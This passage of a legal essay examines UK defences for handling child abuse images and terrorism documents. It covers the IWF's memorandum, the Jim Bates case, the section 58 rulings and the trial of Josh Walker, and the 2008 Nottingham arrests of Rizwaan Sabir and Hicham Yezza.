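It may keep an image for no longer than two years, although the parties can review that period. The limit probably causes little difficulty for hashing, because a hash remains useful after the image is deleted. Under the 1978 Act, a "photograph" includes stored data that can be converted into one, and a hash ordinarily cannot be converted this way. The limit is more of a problem for classifiers, because developers may need the original images after two years to retrain one or find out why it missed something.

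Moderators who attend the IWF's training have to look at abuse images. The memorandum assures them that this "would usually amount to" a legitimate reason for the purposes of preventing or investigating crime. That wording confuses the defence of legitimate reason with the one in section 1B, which trainees would need for opening an image on a screen. No sensible prosecutor would charge a trainee over the difference, but it is an odd mistake in a document meant to explain people's legal position.

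### Who stands behind the IWF

Internet service providers, mobile networks, software and hardware makers, and other partners fund the IWF, so companies pay for the body that tells them what to remove. This gives the IWF close contact with the people who can take an image down, but some funders might prefer fewer or slower notices. The memorandum contains no specific safeguard against pressure from funders.

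Section 1B names Ofcom and GCHQ but not the IWF. The IWF says that prosecutors and police recognise its status in the memorandum, which they link to section 46. An analyst who had to defend herself in court would rely on the same statutory wording as anyone else and would have to prove that she needed to make the image. In practice, she is protected because police and prosecutors have agreed in writing that her work is legitimate.

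The memorandum has the advantage that prosecutors and police can approve a new use of the images, such as training a classifier, without waiting for Parliament. They could also withdraw their approval without Parliament, though that seems very unlikely while the police depend on the IWF's work. Ofcom does not run the risk of losing its permission in this way.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, or nearly three times the 2025 half-year average. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, and some images showed children under two (IWF, 2026). These figures depend partly on where the IWF's analysts looked. Ministers might also authorise the IWF to test AI models under the 2026 Act.

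The legal basis for hotlines varies across the European Union. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish possession and similar acts committed "without right", the phrase used in the Budapest Convention. Its introductory recitals mention hotlines that report abuse as organisations that national law may relieve of responsibility. A member state can therefore protect its hotline by statute, an agreement with prosecutors or a general defence.

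In February 2024 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2011 directive with a new version, known as the recast, partly to give hotlines a clearer legal basis. EU governments settled their negotiating position in December 2024, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2025. The British arrangement is more detailed than the 2011 directive on what a hotline may keep and for how long, but it has less formal authority than a national statute passed to protect hotlines.

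### Copies for the defence

Section 1B also covers copies made for criminal proceedings, and both the prosecution and the defence need such copies. An expert may have to examine a whole disk to find out whether a virus put the images there or someone else was using the computer.

*Dealing with Evidence of paedophile images* (lawweb.in, 2013) reproduces British police guidance on what to do when the prosecution and defence disagree about access to the images. Their technical experts first meet to discuss whether the defence needs a full copy. If it does, the police may let the defence expert work in private on police premises. The officer in charge can allow the work to take place elsewhere if the expert signs an undertaking to keep the images secure and to copy them only as its terms allow. An expert who breaks the undertaking may face prosecution. If the two sides still can't agree on access,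 a court decides.

SCL's *Management of Evidence in Child Pornography Trials* describes a case in which this worked smoothly. The defence expert gave the police analyst a large empty hard disk, and the analyst returned it with copies of the data from both of the defendant's computers.

In *Crown Prosecution Service v LR*, prosecutors defied a judge's order to copy 240 images. The defendant said that some or all of the pictures showed adults, so he and his lawyers needed to go through them one by one. The prosecution offered a room at the court, with a police officer watching from nearby. Pearson (2010), the trial judge, inspected the rooms and found that they were not soundproof, so the officer would probably overhear the defendant talking to his lawyers. The judge halted the case until the prosecution complied with the order.

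Pearson had handled scores of image cases, but he seems to have relied on the wrong defence. To reassure prosecution staff that they could safely make the copies, he wrongly treated legitimate reason as a defence to taking or making an image. The exception for criminal proceedings in section 1B would have addressed their worry. When he asked the prosecution for the memorandum, nobody could produce a copy. His ruling suggests that even experienced lawyers had trouble distinguishing the two defences.

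### The arrest of Jim Bates

Jim Bates had worked for many years as a computer expert in criminal cases, often appearing for people accused of downloading abuse images. He was a prominent critic of Operation Ore, a British police investigation that led to thousands of arrests. In 2008 a court convicted him of perjury for claiming an engineering degree he did not have. The judge said that he had real expertise and was "not a charlatan". The conviction effectively ended his work as an expert witness, but he continued to advise on cases.

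In June 2008 Bates and a colleague, Chris Magee, went to a police station in Bristol and copied a hard drive for a defendant's case. Bates said he had done the same thing many times before. That September, police arrested both men on suspicion of conspiracy to possess indecent images and later released them on bail, as The Register's *Paedo case expert Jim Bates arrested on child porn charge* (2008) reported. Bates said the police "had only to ask" if they wanted the drive back.

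Officers took 87 hard drives and a reported 2,500 printed images from his home. According to *Cops to defy courts over return of indecent material* (2009), published by the London solicitors' association LCCSA, they believed he had obtained the copied material by deception. They also believed his perjury conviction had ended his status as an expert, and with it any claim that the material was legally privileged, meaning confidential because it belonged to a client's defence.

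The High Court disagreed in May 2009 and quashed the search warrant. According to LCCSA's summary of the ruling, *Bates v Chief Constable of Avon & Somerset* (2009), the police and magistrates knew that Bates had been an expert witness for years, so they could not reasonably have been satisfied that his computers held no privileged material. The court also held that discrediting an expert may weaken his evidence but does not remove his status as an expert.

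The police had to return what they had taken. Under a draft of the order, Bates would hold the printed images sealed and untouched until the two sides agreed what to do with them, according to The Register's *Police chief tilts at windmills in 'porn' disk case* (2009). The chief constable, Colin Port, said he would rather risk prison than comply. He argued that returning indecent images to anyone went against common sense, and that the printed ones "must have come from somewhere". Bates replied that they came from active and archived cases, and that officers had already identified them as such, The Register (2009) reported.

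In June three judges criticised Port for defying the order but did not send him to prison, because he had by then promised to obey it. The summary in *Bates, Regina (on the Application of) v Chief Constable of Avon* (2009) says they regretted that getting this promise had taken further proceedings, though they thought Bates might have done better to ask for a correction to the order.

Bates won on the law of search warrants eight months after his arrest, so the High Court did not have to decide whether section 1B excused the copying. He had a reasonable argument that it did, since the section requires the copy to be necessary for criminal proceedings and does not mention whether the person who made it could give evidence in court. But the memorandum requires a person to have a recognised role, and the police thought he no longer had one.

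The older drives raised the question of how long someone with an exemption may keep the images. Peter Sommer, an academic and expert witness, told The Register that even people with a statutory exemption must wipe the images once their instructions end, because otherwise anyone with an inappropriate interest could hide behind the exemption. The rule is sensible, but it can be hard to tell when a case is over. The drives that Bates had copied in Bristol were connected with an appeal, and an expert who deletes everything after a conviction may have nothing left to examine if new evidence turns up.

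Deleting a file may not end a forensic expert's possession of it either. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person does not possess deleted images that they cannot retrieve. Most people could rely on that ruling if traces of an image remained on an old computer's disk. It would be much harder for a forensic expert, who has the software and skill to recover deleted files.

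## Reasonable excuse: holding terrorism documents

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime in Britain to download or possess a bomb-making manual, but a reasonable excuse is a defence to both. Since 2019 the section has named academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Someone who downloads an abuse image for research has no such defence.

### What section 58 prohibits

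A person commits the offence by collecting or recording information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or by possessing a document, including an electronic one, that contains such information. The maximum sentence was originally ten years, and Parliament raised it to 15 years from 12 April 2019.

Viewing such a document over the internet became an offence on the same day, even if the viewer did not save it. The government wanted the law to reach people who stream terrorist material instead of downloading it, according to the Home Office's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* (2025).

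Police found a version of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a collection of bomb recipes and tips on petty fraud, in the downloads folder of Daniel Creagh's phone. He said he thought he had just read it, and that if he had downloaded it he had not realised. A jury acquitted him in March 2018 (Hill, 2018, *R v Daniel Creagh*). That account would help him much less now, because the change in the law made reading the book online an offence unless the reader has a reasonable excuse.

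Prosecutors must prove that the defendant had control of the document, knew he had it and knew what kind of information it contained. They do not have to prove that he meant to help a terrorist, or that a terrorist was likely to see it.

Section 57 makes it an offence to possess any article, such as a manual or a bag of fertiliser, in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that the holder has it for a purpose connected with terrorism. It is a defence that the holder had no such purpose. Glanville, in a 2008 article for Index on Censorship, described the case of Aabid Khan, who was sentenced to 12 years under section 57. The main evidence was a library of weapons manuals and videos, and there did not appear to have been a plot. The Crown Prosecution Service said the offence let police act before anyone had formed a particular plan.

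The Court of Appeal had limited section 57 earlier that year in *R v Zafar*. In *Altimimi, R. v*, a barrister summarised that ruling as requiring some direct connection between the material and a proposed act of terrorism. A genuine researcher therefore has a complete answer to a section 57 charge. She is at greater risk under section 58, because she can commit that offence without any terrorist purpose and so has to rely on having a reasonable excuse.

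### *R v K*: documents of practical use

K faced three charges under section 58 at Leeds Crown Court. One concerned a CD-ROM of an al-Qaeda training manual. The others concerned *Zaad-e-Mujahid*, on how to organise and train a jihadist movement, and *The Absent Obligation*, which argues that Muslims must work to establish an Islamic state. His lawyers wanted the case stopped, arguing that section 58 was too vague for anyone to know how to obey it and that Parliament had never meant it to cover theology or propaganda.

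In *K v R* (2008), the Court of Appeal asked the prosecutor how far the offence went. He said it would cover an A to Z street atlas of London if the owner meant to give the atlas to a terrorist who needed directions to a target. He also said the offence covered documents that merely urged people to commit terrorism.

The court rejected both answers. Lord Phillips, the Lord Chief Justice, held that a document falls within section 58 only if it is likely to give practical assistance to a terrorist. The information must also be of a kind that "calls for an explanation". Prosecutors may use outside evidence to show what the information is, for example by decoding it, but not to turn an innocent-looking document into a terrorist one. The court found the offence clear enough with those limits, so it dismissed K's appeal. It did not decide which of his three documents qualified.

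The ruling excludes much research material from section 58. A historian needs no excuse to keep sermons, manifestos and recruitment posters, provided they contain no practical instructions. In June 2008 the court applied the same test to Samina Malik's conviction and found it unsafe, because the jury might have convicted her over material that the section did not cover (summarised in LCCSA, *R v Samina Hussain Malik*, 2008).

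The court was much more generous about the excuse itself, holding that any purpose other than assisting terrorism was a reasonable excuse, even a criminal one. The judges had asked the prosecutor about someone who had instructions for making explosives because he planned to rob a bank, and on their reading he would have a reasonable excuse.

### *R v G* and *R v J*: the excuse must be reasonable

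That part of *K* stood for about a year. Officers repeatedly searched the cell of G, a young prisoner, in 2006 and early 2007, and found explosives textbooks, a diagram of a pipe bomb and accurate maps of a Territorial Army centre in Chesterfield, with the armoury marked. He said he had left the material for them to find to "wind up" the staff, who he believed were provoking him. A psychiatrist diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia and concluded that G had collected the information as a direct consequence of his illness.

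The trial judge ruled that neither G's illness nor his wish to annoy prison officers could be a reasonable excuse, though he could imagine academic research being one. Five days later the Court of Appeal decided *K*, and in *G v R* (2008) it followed that ruling and allowed G's appeal because annoying prison officers is not a terrorist purpose.

J had several hundred hours of recordings and several thousand pages of documents, much of it extremist and some with an express terrorist purpose. He pleaded guilty to four charges under section 58, then withdrew his pleas after *K*, according to the case note *R v G; R v J* by 5KBW, the prosecuting barristers' chambers. The judge held that, under *K*, the prosecution had to prove a terrorist purpose if J raised an excuse.

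In March 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the prosecution in both cases, and J then pleaded guilty again. Lord Rodger explained in *R v G; R v J* (2009), a law report reproduced by Mental Health Law Online, that *K* had in effect replaced the section 58 defence with the one in section 57. Parliament had written two different offences, and the word "reasonable" had to have some meaning. A plan to rob a bank might explain why someone had bomb-making instructions without excusing it. The excuse had to be objectively reasonable, and G's illness could not make his excuse reasonable.

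The result was hard on G. Solicitors Journal's *Being unreasonable* criticised the law for expecting reasonable conduct from a man whose illness had taken away his reason, and for giving him no defence because he was not legally insane. But the Lords were right about the bank robber, and the objective test makes little difference to a researcher whose work most people would consider worthwhile.

Prosecutors tried to narrow the defence further in *AY, R. v* (2010). The defendant had two explosives handbooks and videos on making bombs and a suicide vest. He said he had downloaded them in Sweden to help Somalis defend themselves against an invasion. The prosecution argued that a defendant's purpose was irrelevant to whether he had a reasonable excuse, or at least that he could not rely on a plan to use the information in combat.

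The Court of Appeal disagreed, because an excuse for having something nearly always involves what the person wanted it for. It gave the examples of a student sponsored by the think tank Chatham House to write a thesis on guerrilla warfare, and a bomb disposal expert preparing to teach soldiers. A judge may withhold an excuse from the jury only if no reasonable jury could accept it.

The court also accepted that holding more dangerous information is harder to excuse. It pointed out that AY claimed to have given up his plan before his arrest, so the jury might have to decide whether he had a reasonable excuse for *still* having the files. A researcher could face the same difficulty if she kept a bomb manual for years after finishing her project.

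### A lighter burden than for abuse images

Although section 58(3) requires the defendant "to prove" a reasonable excuse, section 118 of the same Act makes this an evidential burden rather than a legal one. Once the defendant has raised the excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Under *AY*, the prosecution can do this by showing either that the explanation is untrue or that it would not be a reasonable excuse even if true. It does not have to establish the defendant's real reason.

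Someone who copies an abuse image to report a crime bears the legal burden of proving the defence. So if jurors think a man who saved a bomb manual and an abuse image might have meant to report them but probably didn't, they could acquit him over the manual but would have to convict him of making the image.

The terrorism offence places a lighter burden on the defendant even though it carries the longer maximum sentence. This may be justified because many more people have innocent reasons to read about explosives, including chemists, soldiers, historians and people following the news. Reading a bomb manual also doesn't invade a child's privacy, as viewing an abuse image does. But a manual can help someone kill people, so it isn't obvious that raising a defence should be easier for its holder.

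### The trial of Josh Walker

Josh Walker studied international politics at Aberystwyth University and belonged to a group that played "crisis games", acting out emergencies to learn how governments make decisions under pressure. In 2015 he was helping to organise a game between terrorists and the security services. He used his library account to find and print part of *The Anarchist Cookbook* so that the terrorist team would have realistic weapons and tactics.

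The group had already had trouble with the police after a cleaner found notes about an invented terrorist plot from an earlier game and reported them. This time the students planned to destroy everything, and they burned their papers on a barbecue at the beach. But Walker had been drinking whisky and smoking cannabis, and forgot to burn the book, according to The Intercept's *How the U.K. Prosecuted a Student on Terrorism Charges* (2017).

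In 2016 he went to Syria and spent about six months with the YPG, a Kurdish-led militia fighting Islamic State. Police arrested him when he landed in Britain that December. They did not charge him over the fighting, but they searched his room in Aberystwyth and found the printout in a drawer under his bed.

At Birmingham Crown Court in October 2017, Walker's barrister asked the judge to stop the case, arguing that it interfered disproportionately with free expression. The judge refused. The prosecution accepted that Walker was not planning an attack, but argued that a radicalised person might find his copy and use it, and that he had kept it because he was curious about its contents. A Ministry of Defence explosives expert said the instructions were credible, but much of the same information was available in other books. She could not name a terrorist case she had worked on that involved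 the *Cookbook*.

Walker offered two excuses. He said he had printed the book for an educational game and had afterwards forgotten that he had it. Three other students confirmed his account of the game. The jury acquitted him after about an hour.

In *Is your library criminal*, his barrister, Bennathan (2017), wrote that the jury had decided that owning a book without intending to harm anyone was a reasonable excuse. That probably reads too much into the verdict, because juries do not give reasons. The game could excuse his having the printout in 2015, but it less easily excuses the year and a half the printout stayed in the drawer. The jurors may have acquitted him because they believed he had forgotten it. As with legitimate reason, his acquittal does not protect other students.

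Bennathan's criticism of the prosecutors is more persuasive. He pointed out that the Lords in *R v G* had trusted them to use "a wise discretion" about which cases to bring. The Director of Public Prosecutions had to consent to the charge, and did so even though nobody suspected the man of planning violence.

Hill, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reviewed the Creagh case the following year and found no defect in section 58. He listed other defendants whom courts had sentenced over the same book, including Roger Smith, who received two years in 2017 but had also committed explosives offences. Hill noted that prosecutors generally use section 58 alongside other charges, and wrote that they should use it alone only where there is a clear case for trial. Walker's case does not appear to have met that standard.

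### Why Parliament named research and journalism

In 2018 the government introduced the bill that made online viewing an offence. The version then under discussion would have applied to people who watched terrorist videos three or more times. In *NMA Writes to Minister Over Counter Terrorism Concerns*, the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, warned that this could criminalise reporters researching stories and that the defence would put the burden on them. It was only partly right about the burden, because a reporter has to raise the excuse but does not have to prove it. The final Act has no minimum number of viewings.

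Lord Paddick, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed that a person with a reasonable excuse should not commit the offence at all. Baroness Williams, the Home Office minister, replied that this would change nothing in practice, because the police would still have to investigate and prosecutors would still have to disprove the excuse. Paddick answered that it would matter to an officer deciding whether to arrest someone. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Bill* (2018).

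Williams was right about the trial, where section 118 already requires the prosecution to disprove the excuse. But Paddick had a point about what happens before trial. In 2008, police held two men in Nottingham for six days over a document that one of them wanted for his studies.

The government would not restructure the offence, but it offered an amendment listing reasonable excuses. When Earl Howe moved the amendment in December 2018, he said it responded to calls in both Houses for greater certainty about which legitimate activities would count. The Home Office's *Overarching Fact Sheet* (2019) described it as a clarification.

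The amendment became section 58(3A). Under it, a person has a reasonable excuse if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document was likely to contain terrorist information, or if they acted "for the purposes of" academic research or carrying out work as a journalist.

Section 58(3A) seems to change the law as well as clarify it. Under *AY*, prosecutors could accept that a defendant was doing research and still argue that the excuse was unreasonable. The section appears to rule out that argument by making academic research a reasonable excuse, so the prosecution has to prove that the defendant was not doing such research. Researchers do not have to show that they needed the document, stored it safely or had anyone's permission, though a jury might doubt their account if none of these were true.

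### Who counts as an academic researcher?

The Act does not define "academic research". The phrase could mean scholarly research by anyone, or research within a university. The first reading fits the wording better, since Parliament named an activity and did not mention a post or an employer. But "academic" must exclude some research, and the most obvious candidate is private study by someone with no training and no plan to publish.

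Section 58(3A) is also unclear about mixed motives. Unlike the German exemption for abuse images, it does not require the permitted purpose to be the only one, so a student who sympathises with the group she is studying could still claim to be doing research. The prosecution would probably use her sympathies to argue that the research was a pretext.

People outside the named categories can still use the general defence, because the list of excuses is not exhaustive. They must at least leave the jury unsure whether their purpose was reasonable.

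A doctoral student writing about how bomb-making instructions spread online is in the strongest position. She can download a manual, and her emails to her supervisor would easily be enough evidence to raise the excuse. Her position would be weaker if she downloaded 50 manuals for a thesis about one of them, or kept them after graduating. The excuse applies only to section 58. If she posted the manual on a public website, she could be charged separately with distributing a terrorist publication under the Terrorism Act 2006, if prosecutors could prove that she intended to encourage or assist terrorism or was reckless about it.

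An undergraduate reading for a dissertation could probably claim the same protection. A game like Walker's is more doubtful because, although it was educational, the students used the book as a prop and did not study it. He might still need the general defence today.

A think-tank analyst who publishes on terrorism has a good claim to be doing academic research, even without a university post. A think tank sponsored the student in the *AY* example, but the court was discussing the general defence, years before Parliament added the new words.

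A novelist whose villain builds a bomb is not an academic or, usually, a journalist, so she would have to rely on the general defence. A contract and draft chapters would be enough to raise it, and a jury might well accept that she needed to know how a bomb-maker works and what can go wrong. It might be less sympathetic if she had kept exact quantities and assembly instructions that the novel didn't need. She is still better off than the actor Chris Langham, who had no such defence to making abuse images.

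A researcher with no institution depends heavily on evidence of her work. Suppose she is a retired chemist who has published two articles on the history of homemade explosives and is working on a third. She could argue that this is academic research, and if the judge disagreed, she could still ask the jury to find her excuse reasonable. Her articles, notes and letters to other historians would support both arguments. If she had published nothing and collected manuals because they interested her, she would have little to offer except curiosity, which the prosecution at Walker's trial treated as a reason to convict.

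## The Nottingham arrests of 2008: a defence does not prevent arrest

Rizwaan Sabir had a strong excuse for possessing a terrorism manual. In 2008 he was a master's student at the University of Nottingham, preparing a dissertation on al-Qaeda in Iraq and a PhD proposal on radical Islam. He had downloaded the manual from a US government website. Police held him for six days under the Terrorism Act, along with the friend to whom he had sent it, then released them both without charge.

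### The manual

American officials called the document the *Al Qaeda Training Manual*, but its original title was *Military Studies in the Jihad against the Tyrants*. Rod Thornton, a former soldier who lectured on terrorism at Nottingham, wrote a conference paper about the case, *Radicalisation at universities or radicalisation by universities?* (Thornton, 2011). He writes that British police found the document in Manchester in 2000 and that it probably came from an Egyptian group.

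The US Department of Justice put an edited, 145-page version of the manual online. Nottingham students could order a fuller, 174-page edition through the university library's inter-library loans. Blackwell's, Waterstones and WH Smith also sold the manual, Sabir wrote in Al Jazeera's *Damages for my unjust ‘terror’ arrest* (2011). An early report, *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law* (Newman, 2008), gave its length as 1,500 pages, probably by mistake. Thornton says the police asked him about a different text of that length, the *Encyclopaedia of Afghan Jihad*, so somebody may have confused the two.

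Section 58 makes it an offence to hold information useful to a terrorist, and it can cover a document that anyone can buy or borrow, as Josh Walker's trial showed. The police told Sabir that the manual contained such information, but Thornton considers it archaic and points out that it does not explain how to make a bomb. The Court of Appeal had left open whether the al-Qaeda manual in K's case contained such information, and no court ruled on Sabir's copy.

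### From an office computer to a police cell

Hicham Yezza was an administrator in Nottingham's School of Modern Languages and a former PhD student who edited a political magazine. He was advising Sabir on the PhD proposal and had an office printer. In January 2008 Sabir sent him the manual and two journal articles to print. According to Thornton, Yezza agreed to print only the shortest of the three, and the files stayed on his computer for months.

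On Monday 12 May Yezza was off work. A colleague used his password, with his consent, to look for a document on his computer and saw the three files. Staff told the registrar, the university's senior administrator, and the university contacted the police that evening. Officers from the West Midlands counter-terrorism unit arrived the next day and searched the office.

Sabir arrived on the Wednesday morning, found a guard at Yezza's door and asked what was going on. He texted Yezza and left him a phone message. Plain-clothes officers arrested Sabir shortly afterwards. When Yezza got the message, he came to the campus to find out what had happened to his office, and officers arrested him too.

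Sabir told Harper, in an interview in *Terrorism, Muslimness and Islamophobia*, that the police first accused him of impeding their investigation by asking questions. They did not know he had sent the manual until he told them that day. The police did not arrest a white lecturer who had asked the same questions that morning.

### What the police need for an arrest

Under section 41 of the Terrorism Act 2000, an officer may arrest without a warrant anyone the officer reasonably suspects of being a terrorist. The Act defines a terrorist as someone who has been concerned in the commission, preparation or instigation of acts of terrorism, or who has committed one of several offences, including the one in section 58. The officer does not have to think the person is more likely than not to be a terrorist. In 2008 the police could hold a suspect for up to 48 hours on their own authority, and for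 up to 28 days if a judge agreed.

Suppose officers think there is a 15% chance that a student with a bomb manual is planning an attack. If they have reasonable grounds for thinking so, that could be enough to arrest him. Prosecutors would normally need to think a conviction more likely than not before they charged him, and a jury would have to be sure of his guilt. His research might persuade prosecutors not to charge him under section 58, or a jury to acquit him, but at the time of the arrest it is only an explanation that the police have to check.

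Police arrested Sabir between the rulings in *K* and *R v G*, when any purpose other than helping terrorists would have excused him under section 58. That defence made no obvious difference to how long they held him.

A research purpose also did not rule out the wider suspicion required for arrest under section 41, since a person can study terrorism and still be planning an attack. Officers searched the home that Sabir shared with his extended family, who had to stay out for 24 hours. The officers took library books and course handouts, including works on Nietzsche and postmodern social theory, and examined the family's laptops and phones.

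The police also questioned Sabir's lecturers. Thornton, who was responsible for the department's postgraduates, spent about three hours with them on the Friday and two on the Saturday. He told them about the dissertation, and an officer faxed Sabir's proposal to his superiors. But the manual was not in the bibliography of either of Sabir's proposals, and Thornton says nobody told him which document had led to the arrests. On the Sunday the police took a statement from a professor of Romance literature, who did not think the manual was normal research material. They then told Sabir's lawyer that they would question Sabir about the professor's opinion.

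Sabir told Harper that it was clear within 48 to 72 hours that he was an ordinary postgraduate, but that the investigation carried on regardless. The police were mainly considering a charge under section 58. When he learned that they did not need to prove a terrorist purpose, he concluded that being a researcher was "probably too little and too late". He was too pessimistic about a trial, where the prosecution would have had to disprove his excuse. But he had good reason to worry that prosecutors might charge him and leave a jury to decide.

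The police released both men on Tuesday 20 May. Some accounts, including Sabir's, say the detention lasted seven days because they count both the first day and the last. The 2019 amendment on academic research would give a student in Sabir's position a stronger defence once the police had spoken to his tutor, but it would not stop them from arresting him first.

A low threshold for arrest also leaves room for prejudice. Thornton writes that during his interview, an exasperated officer remarked that none of this would be happening if the student were "blonde, Swedish and at Oxford University". Sabir, a British Muslim of Pakistani descent, later sued for racial discrimination, but the case never came to trial.

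### Who decides what counts as research?

The university first said it had called the police because Yezza was neither an academic nor a student, so there was "no reasonable rationale" for him to have the manual. It also said it had tried to reach him first, which both men dispute, according to The Guardian's *Rizwaan Sabir wins compensation from police* (2011). The vice-chancellor, Sir Colin Campbell, defended the decision that June in a letter to the press, *Freedom still reigns*. He wrote that the university had a duty to its staff, students and the public, and had passed its concerns to the proper investigating body without making any judgement of its own.

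About a week after the call, the registrar wrote in a statement to the police, quoted by Thornton, that he saw "no valid reason whatsoever" for the three documents to exist and be available to Yezza. One of them was an article from *Foreign Affairs*, a leading journal of international relations.

Thornton mainly criticises the fact that nobody assessed the risk before calling the police. The university told its staff that senior managers had assessed the risk and made the decision together. From internal documents that Thornton and Sabir obtained under freedom of information law, it appears that the registrar made the decision alone or with only the head of security. Government guidance at the time was that universities should seek legal advice if they were unsure whether a publication was lawful.

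Thornton was a party to the dispute, and the university had already disciplined him over it. But he quotes the documents at length, and it is hard to disagree with him that someone should have searched for the manual online or asked a terrorism lecturer about it. That would have shown where the manual came from, but only Yezza or Sabir could have explained why an administrator had it.

His account of the law is less reliable. He argues that an appeal ruling of February 2008, *R v Zafar*, gave everyone in Britain the right to possess the manual, but that ruling concerned section 57, not the section 58 offence that the police were mainly considering. *Researchers have no 'right' to study terrorist materials* (Newman, 2008) reports more cautious advice from a barrister, Oliver Blunt, that academics could look at such material but had no right to possess it, so a genuine researcher who saved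 a copy would have to rely on a defence. His advice about looking is now out of date, because since 2019 viewing the material online has needed an excuse too.

On his release, the police gave Sabir a written warning that they might arrest him again if they found him with another copy of the manual. They added that the university did not consider it legitimate for him to hold it for research. His personal tutor, Bettina Renz, and Thornton both said they had told the police the opposite. The university complained that the police had not let it help draft the warning, while police officers told a university inquiry that it was for universities to decide what students could read. If prosecutors had charged Sabir, a jury, rather than the police or the university, would have decided whether his excuse was reasonable.

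In July Campbell told staff in a statement that there was no "right" to research terrorist materials but no prohibition on it either. He said researchers would probably have a defence, although the police might hold them "for some time" while investigating. This was a fairly accurate description of the law. He also said that the manual was "operational or tactical" rather than political or strategic. Vanessa Pupavac, a lecturer in international relations, objected that scholars needed to study both kinds of material, particularly since many terrorists had clearer tactics than political goals. Nottingham's own master's course that year had set an essay on a terrorist group's "techniques, tactics and procedures".

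Thornton presented his paper in April 2011. By then, he says, he had been through seven disciplinary hearings and received a formal written warning. After he spoke out, Campbell's successor as vice-chancellor suspended him, and he was still suspended that September, according to Sabir's Al Jazeera article. He left the university in 2012.

### What happened to the two men

The police rearrested Yezza almost immediately, on immigration grounds. He was Algerian and had lived in Britain for 13 years. According to *The case of Hicham Yezza* (Athwal, 2009), the authorities had never challenged his right to live and work there during that time. The Home Office tried to deport him within days. It cancelled the deportation after protests and an application for judicial review, but kept him in detention for another three weeks.

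Prosecutors then charged him with avoiding immigration enforcement by deception. They alleged that he had falsely claimed to have a valid stamp in his passport, according to Times Higher Education's *University of Nottingham* (2008). He pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him on 12 February 2009 after a trial that Rai (2009), in *Free Hicham!*, called surprisingly brief. In March the judge sentenced him to nine months in prison. He was released on 12 August, according to SchNEWS's *Cease and Resist* (2009). A defence under section 58 could not have helped him against the immigration charge. A police investigation can do lasting damage to someone with an immigration problem even if it finds no terrorism.

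Sabir had no such problem, but the police kept stopping him. He told Harper that officers used their border powers to stop him four times and detained him for questioning two of those times. When he flew home from Spain in 2010, they held him for nearly two hours and asked, among other things, whether he thought terrorists had human rights. Police also stopped him repeatedly at the roadside.

He sued Nottinghamshire Police for false imprisonment and under the race relations, human rights and data protection Acts. The police settled in September 2011, days before the trial. In their statement in Times Higher Education's *Police pay £20k to Nottingham student arrested over terror manual* (2011), they conceded little about the arrest itself.

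| Subject | Outcome of the settlement |
|---|---|
| Arrest and detention in 2008 | No admission of liability; the police maintained that both were legal, proportionate and necessary |
| Search of Sabir and his car in February 2010 | The police admitted that officers had acted on a mistaken belief, and apologised |
| Police records about him | The police agreed to amend some of them "to give them greater clarity" |
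| Money | £20,000 and his legal costs |

A police spokesman described the payment as mainly an economic decision, made to avoid the cost of a trial. Sabir replied that the police do not pay £20,000, clear a man's intelligence file and apologise to him if they have acted reasonably. *Police pay Muslim student £20k over wrongful terror arrest* (Buaras, 2011) reported both positions. Defendants sometimes settle claims they expect to win, so the payment does not prove the arrest was unlawful. Sabir also had financial reasons to settle, as his lawyers were worried about what he would have to pay if he lost, according to *UK: Papers, please*, Statewatch's review of his later book.

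The corrections to Sabir's file may have mattered more to his daily life than the compensation. The file had wrongly recorded a conviction for terrorism, which helps to explain the stops. Soni (2011), in *Student compensated after terror arrest*, reported that officers had also noted his hooded top, the poor state of his trainers and his "attitude". Sabir had no acquittal to point to, and had to sue before he could get the record corrected.

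Thornton discovered that the West Midlands force had used his interview as evidence, and he complained about how officers had presented it. It emerged in 2012 that the force's internal inquiry had upheld five of his eight complaints. The inquiry found that notes of senior officers' meetings contained "made up" comments attributed to him about the manual and Sabir's research, according to BBC News' *Rizwaan Sabir arrest notes 'made up'*. The force still decided that nobody had a case to answer for misconduct, and Thornton took his complaint to the police watchdog. The finding is serious because a tutor's opinion is the main thing that could clear a student before charge, and senior officers had received a false version of it.

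*Police admit fabricating terror evidence against innocent Muslim student* (Buaras, 2012) also reported that a former counter-terrorism chief had written that Sabir would have been charged under the law as it stood by then. That is possible, because by 2012 an excuse had to be objectively reasonable, but a dissertation would still have been a strong excuse.

Sabir became an academic and described the arrest in *The Suspect*, published in 2022. He argues that it reflected how British police treat Muslims in general and was not an isolated mistake. He also describes how it affected his health. He came to believe that people were entering his home and that friends might be working for the security services, and he sometimes slept in his car. Doctors diagnosed acute psychosis after a breakdown in 2013, according to Informed Comment's *Review of Rizwaan Sabir, The Suspect* (2023), and he later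 learned that his symptoms were connected to trauma.

### Universities build a register

Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, published guidance in October 2012 on handling "security-sensitive research". The philosopher Tom Sorell wrote it, following discussions in the sector that began in 2008. He used an al-Qaeda manual as his example of a document that could be useful to scholars and alarming to the police, though he did not recount the Nottingham arrests.

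In Universities UK's *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities* (2012), Sorell proposed that researchers declare security-sensitive work on an ethics form. Once they had approval, they would keep the documents in a password-protected folder on a university server and not pass them on. An ethics officer, usually a senior academic, could see researchers' names and document titles but not open the files. If the police or a colleague found worrying material, they would ask the ethics officer whether it belonged to a declared researcher. The university would treat it as legitimate if the officer could identify both the material and the person responsible.

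This would probably have helped Sabir. He would have registered the manual, so its absence from his bibliography would have mattered less, and an ethics officer could have confirmed on the Monday evening that a student was using it. Yezza would have been in a weaker position, since he was not a declared researcher and had the file only because Sabir had passed it on, which the rules discourage. The ethics officer could still have matched the title to Sabir's folder and suggested that someone ring Sabir.

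However, the scheme has no legal force. Registration is good evidence of a research purpose, and Sorell thought police who knew about the system would probably treat university material as innocent until proven otherwise. But the police have not promised to ask before making an arrest. A written authority under the section 46 memorandum is a stronger assurance because it protects its holder from investigation.

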